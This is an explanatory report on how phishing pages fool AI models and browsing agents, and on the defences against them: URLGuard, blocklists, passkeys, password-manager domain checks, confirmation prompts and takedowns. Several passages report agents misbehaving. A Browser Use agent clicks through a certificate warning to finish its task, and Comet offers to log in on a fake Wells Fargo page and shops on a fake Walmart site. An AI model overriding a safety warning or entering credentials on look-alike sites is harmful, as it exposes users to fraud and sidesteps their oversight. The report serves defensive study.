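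APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) counts 1,069,681 phishing attacks on 941 brands between April and June 2026. APWG is an industry association whose members include companies that sell anti-phishing services. Half of the brands had five attacks or fewer each. If the two counts cover the same reports, those brands together had at most about 2,350 attacks, or 0.2% of the total.

A list of about 470 heavily attacked brands would therefore cover nearly all the reported attacks. It would not protect customers of a small credit union, and Netcraft suspects that models also recall the addresses of small institutions least reliably. Attacks on obscure brands may also be less likely to be reported to APWG.

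A small organisation's website can be difficult to verify. Several local banks may share a name, so the assistant first has to work out which one the user means. Some banks host their login page on a software supplier's domain, so the genuine page fails a comparison with the bank's main domain. Every site on Google Sites has google.com as its registrable domain, so the reference for an organisation whose only website is there has to include the rest of the address.

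### URLGuard

Without a reference, an assistant can still screen an address for signs of disguise. Kong and colleagues, who built MalURLBench, also built URLGuard, a small separate model that decides whether to pass an address on to the agent. They started with Llama 2 7B, from 2023, because it accepted nearly every disguised address. They trained it on 280 addresses, half of them normal and half disguised in the style of the benchmark's shopping situation, each with an explanation of why it was malicious or harmless. They then tested it on the other nine situations:

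| Situation | Accepted by Llama 2 7B | Accepted by URLGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 99% | 0% |
| Short videos | 99% | 0% |
| Parcel tracking | 96% | 0% |
| News | 94% | 0% |
| Job search | 98% | 1% |
| Food delivery | 94% | 5% |
| Concerts | 100% | 14% |
| Music | 100% | 61% |
| Weather | 100% | 70% |

The published reduction of 30% to 99% is in percentage points and averages 81. URLGuard still accepted about 17% of the addresses. GPT-3.5 Turbo, without any special training, accepted about 15% in the same nine situations before the researchers rewrote the disguises. URLGuard therefore brought an old model that had accepted almost all the addresses down to roughly the same rate as another old model.

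The situations in the attacks were new to URLGuard, but the disguises were of the same kinds as in its training. Kong and colleagues had rewritten disguises to get past other models, but they publish no such test against URLGuard. They acknowledge that its performance on a wider range of attacks "remains untested". They also don't report its false alarms, which matter because a filter that rejected everything would have scored 0% in every row.

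### Blocklists and new sites

A blocklist is a list of addresses already identified as dangerous. The best known is Google's Safe Browsing. The browser checks each page's address against the list and shows a full-page red warning if it finds a match. Because the check uses the address, a listed page triggers the warning even if it is a perfect copy of a bank's login page.

Blocklists are slow because somebody has to find a page before the list can include it. In an older article, the British consumer group Which? says that browsers and security companies normally block a phishing site within hours, but visitors who arrive earlier get no warning. APWG's total equals nearly 12,000 new attacks a day, and attackers often move to a new address once a list includes the old one. A page that depends on search traffic should be easier to catch than one linked from an email, because it has to stay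 online long enough for a search engine to index it.

Ordinary browsers miss many phishing pages, and some AI browsers missed nearly all of them in 2025 tests by LayerX, which sells browser protection. LayerX tried 100 recently reported phishing pages in five browsers. Microsoft Edge blocked 54, Chrome 47 and the AI browser Dia 46. Two other AI browsers, Perplexity's Comet and Genspark, blocked 7 each. In a separate LayerX test, OpenAI's Atlas stopped 5.8% of malicious pages.

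Chrome blocked 47 pages, while Comet and Genspark blocked 7, a gap far too large to be chance. LayerX describes the two as "up to 85% more vulnerable" than Chrome, but 85% is how many fewer pages they blocked. They let through 93 pages compared with Chrome's 53, which is 75% more. LayerX also reports 98% accuracy for its own product but gives no false-alarm rate.

Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, when they asked eight browsing agents to open a harmless page that Google keeps on its blocklist for testing. Six showed no warning: ChatGPT Agent, Comet, Amazon's Nova Act, Google's own Project Mariner, Director and Browser Use. The other two, Claude for Chrome and Claude Computer Use, showed the warning from the browser they ran in. Because the test used a single page, it indicates whether an agent had this protection but doesn't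 measure what share of phishing the protection would stop.

An agent can also ignore a warning. When Ukani and colleagues sent agents to a site whose security certificate did not come from a recognised authority, Browser Use displayed the browser's warning, and its Claude Sonnet model clicked through to finish the task.

These tests are about a year old. Ukani and colleagues reported the problems to the developers before publishing, so some of the agents may be safer now. There is still little independent testing of AI browsers. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025) tested six browsers, including Chrome, Edge and Firefox, against 250 phishing addresses, but it did not include the AI browsers Comet, Dia or Atlas.

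Newer detectors also look at a page's content, which could catch pages not yet on a list. *Google Chrome Adds AI Scam Protection for More Than 1 Billion Users* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Chrome gained Gemini-based scam detection in October. Exact copies of a bank's page would still be hard to catch this way.

### Passkeys and password managers

The next defence ties the user's credentials to one domain. It works even if no list includes the page and the assistant is sure that the page is genuine.

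A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that the user's device or password manager creates for a particular website. The bank stores the public key, and the secret key stays with the user. A login at bank.example then goes like this:

1. The bank's page sends the browser a random number and asks for a bank.example passkey.
2. The browser checks that the page's domain is allowed to use that passkey.
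3. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the random number together with a record of the site's identity.
4. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

At bank-login.example, the login stops at step 2 because the browser has no passkey for that domain and blocks unrelated domains from requesting the bank's passkey. The fraudster could relay a fresh random number from the real bank, but the browser would still block the request. A one-time code sent by text message lacks this protection because a customer can type it into any page.

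Password managers make a similar check. 1Password, for example, offers a saved login only on domains that match the website saved with it. By default it compares the main domain, so a login saved for login.bank.example also appears at bank.example. This protects customers from the fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites, since google.com doesn't match the bank's domain.

| What the user relies on | At bank.example | At bank-login.example |
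|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Signs the user in | The browser refuses to use it |
| Password manager | Offers the password | Offers nothing, but the user can copy the password by hand |
| Password written in the agent's instructions | The agent can type it | The agent can type it |

Users can bypass a password manager's site check by pasting in the password themselves. In *Introducing stronger phishing protection in 1Password*, 1Password community manager 1P_Blake describes users who do this without realising why the password failed to appear. 1Password can now warn people who paste into a password field on a site they haven't saved.

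Fraudsters can get around passkeys too, by using a fake page to tell customers that passkeys are out of order and ask for a password instead. If the bank still accepts passwords, the fraudster can log in with that password.

Neither method protects information that people give to many different sites. A card number has no single correct domain, and a customer at a new shop has no saved login to compare. The protection also ends once the user has logged in. The University of Washington describes a study of seven agentic browsers that differed in how they handled the same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps one site's data away from another.

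### Giving the password to the agent

In the last row of the table, the user has given the agent the password as text, as in LoginTrap, where agents held private data in their instructions. Text isn't tied to a domain, so the browser treats the password like anything else the agent types into a form, and nothing prevents the agent from entering the bank's password at bank-login.example.

Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, write that users previously had to either hand over the password or stop the agent and log in themselves. Their company released an alternative in July 2026. Claude requests a login from 1Password, which shows the user a prompt with matching logins already selected. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the form while Claude stops reading the page. The approval covers only the selected logins and ends with the session.

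This arrangement keeps the password secret from the model and also checks the domain. A product that only hides the password doesn't prevent phishing, because an agent could still type a password it has never seen into a fake page.

The domain check still depends partly on the user. 1Password lets the user search for a login other than the suggested one. When the right login doesn't appear, 1Password advises editing the saved website to match the sign-in page. That is sensible when a bank has changed its address, but on a look-alike site, following this advice would add the fraudster's domain to the bank's login and remove the protection. Passkeys would make this mistake less likely, but the integration does not yet support them.

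### Asking the user

Assistant makers also ask the user to confirm some steps. Chrome's agent has checks for sensitive sites and saved passwords. It also has a broader rule for purchases, payments and messages, but Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" in those cases. The user can follow the agent's steps in a work log and stop it at any time.

Ukani and colleagues found that other products handled the site with the untrusted certificate differently. Project Mariner and Claude Computer Use asked the user what to do. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Nova Act refused to continue, while Director and Browser Use went ahead.

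A confirmation helps only if the person notices what is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested this with 36 people who supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often still very confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, or found evidence of it and misread it. A copied login page also has no obvious fault, though checking a domain is simpler than checking code.

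Some banks used to show each customer a personal image or greeting on the login page, which a fake page would lack. According to Netcraft, banks have mostly dropped these because customers often didn't notice when the image was missing. Reading the address instead is also hard to do reliably, and few people in the study by Albakry and colleagues could.

An agent can also keep people from seeing the clues they normally use to spot a fake site. The security company Guardio, which sells scam protection, gave Comet an email with a link to a fake Wells Fargo login page. Comet opened the link and offered to help the user log in. Guardio wrote that the user "never had the chance to question the domain" (quoted in Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*). Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes another test, in which the company built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch.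 Comet started shopping there despite several signs that the site wasn't Walmart's. Safe Browsing didn't block the new shop.

Ukani and colleagues cite earlier research in which the vast majority of users obeyed full-page browser warnings. Those warnings are rare and indicate a problem, whereas a login confirmation appears on both legitimate and malicious sites. A confirmation prompt would probably work better if it showed a mismatch between the saved and current domains, for example "You saved this password for bank.example, but this page is bank-login.example". None of these studies measured how many people would refuse a login on a look-alike domain.

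### What imitated organisations can do

A bank can't control what assistants read, but it can look for pages that imitate it. Public logs record most new security certificates, so the bank can search those logs for domains containing its name. It can also regularly ask the main assistants the questions its customers ask and check the links in the answers.

When the bank finds a fake page, it can ask the hosting company to remove it or the domain registrar to suspend the domain name. This can take several requests. Cloudflare, whose proxy service stands between visitors and the server that holds the page, was APWG's largest hosting category for phishing sites in the second quarter of 2026, at 34%. A takedown protects everyone, including people whose browser has no blocklist, but it comes after the page has gone online, and the fraudster can put the same page on another domain.

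Defensive registration means buying look-alike domains before a fraudster does. In its 2025 article, Netcraft argues that buying every variant is impractical because the variations are endless, and recommends monitoring and takedowns, which it sells. The article includes no figures for how quickly Netcraft's takedowns work.

Registering every possible variant of a bank's domain name would be expensive. Suppose the bank combines its name with ten extra words such as "login", placing each before or after the name, with or without a hyphen, and registers the results under 1,000 domain endings. That makes 10 × 2 × 2 × 1,000 = 40,000 domains, before counting misspellings. At $10 a year each, they would cost $400,000 a year.

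But a bank could buy only the domains that models are most likely to invent. Netcraft's test of 50 brands produced 28 domains that were unregistered or inactive, about one for every two brands, and more questions would have turned up more domains. Unit 42 tried much harder to make models invent addresses and reported about 250,000 unregistered domains for 913 brands, or roughly 270 per brand. At $10 per domain, registering that many would cost $2,700 a year, which a large bank could easily afford but a small credit union might not want to spend.

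Buying those names would stop others from registering the addresses that models are most likely to invent. It would help much less against search poisoning, where the fraudster can register any available domain and try to get it into the results.
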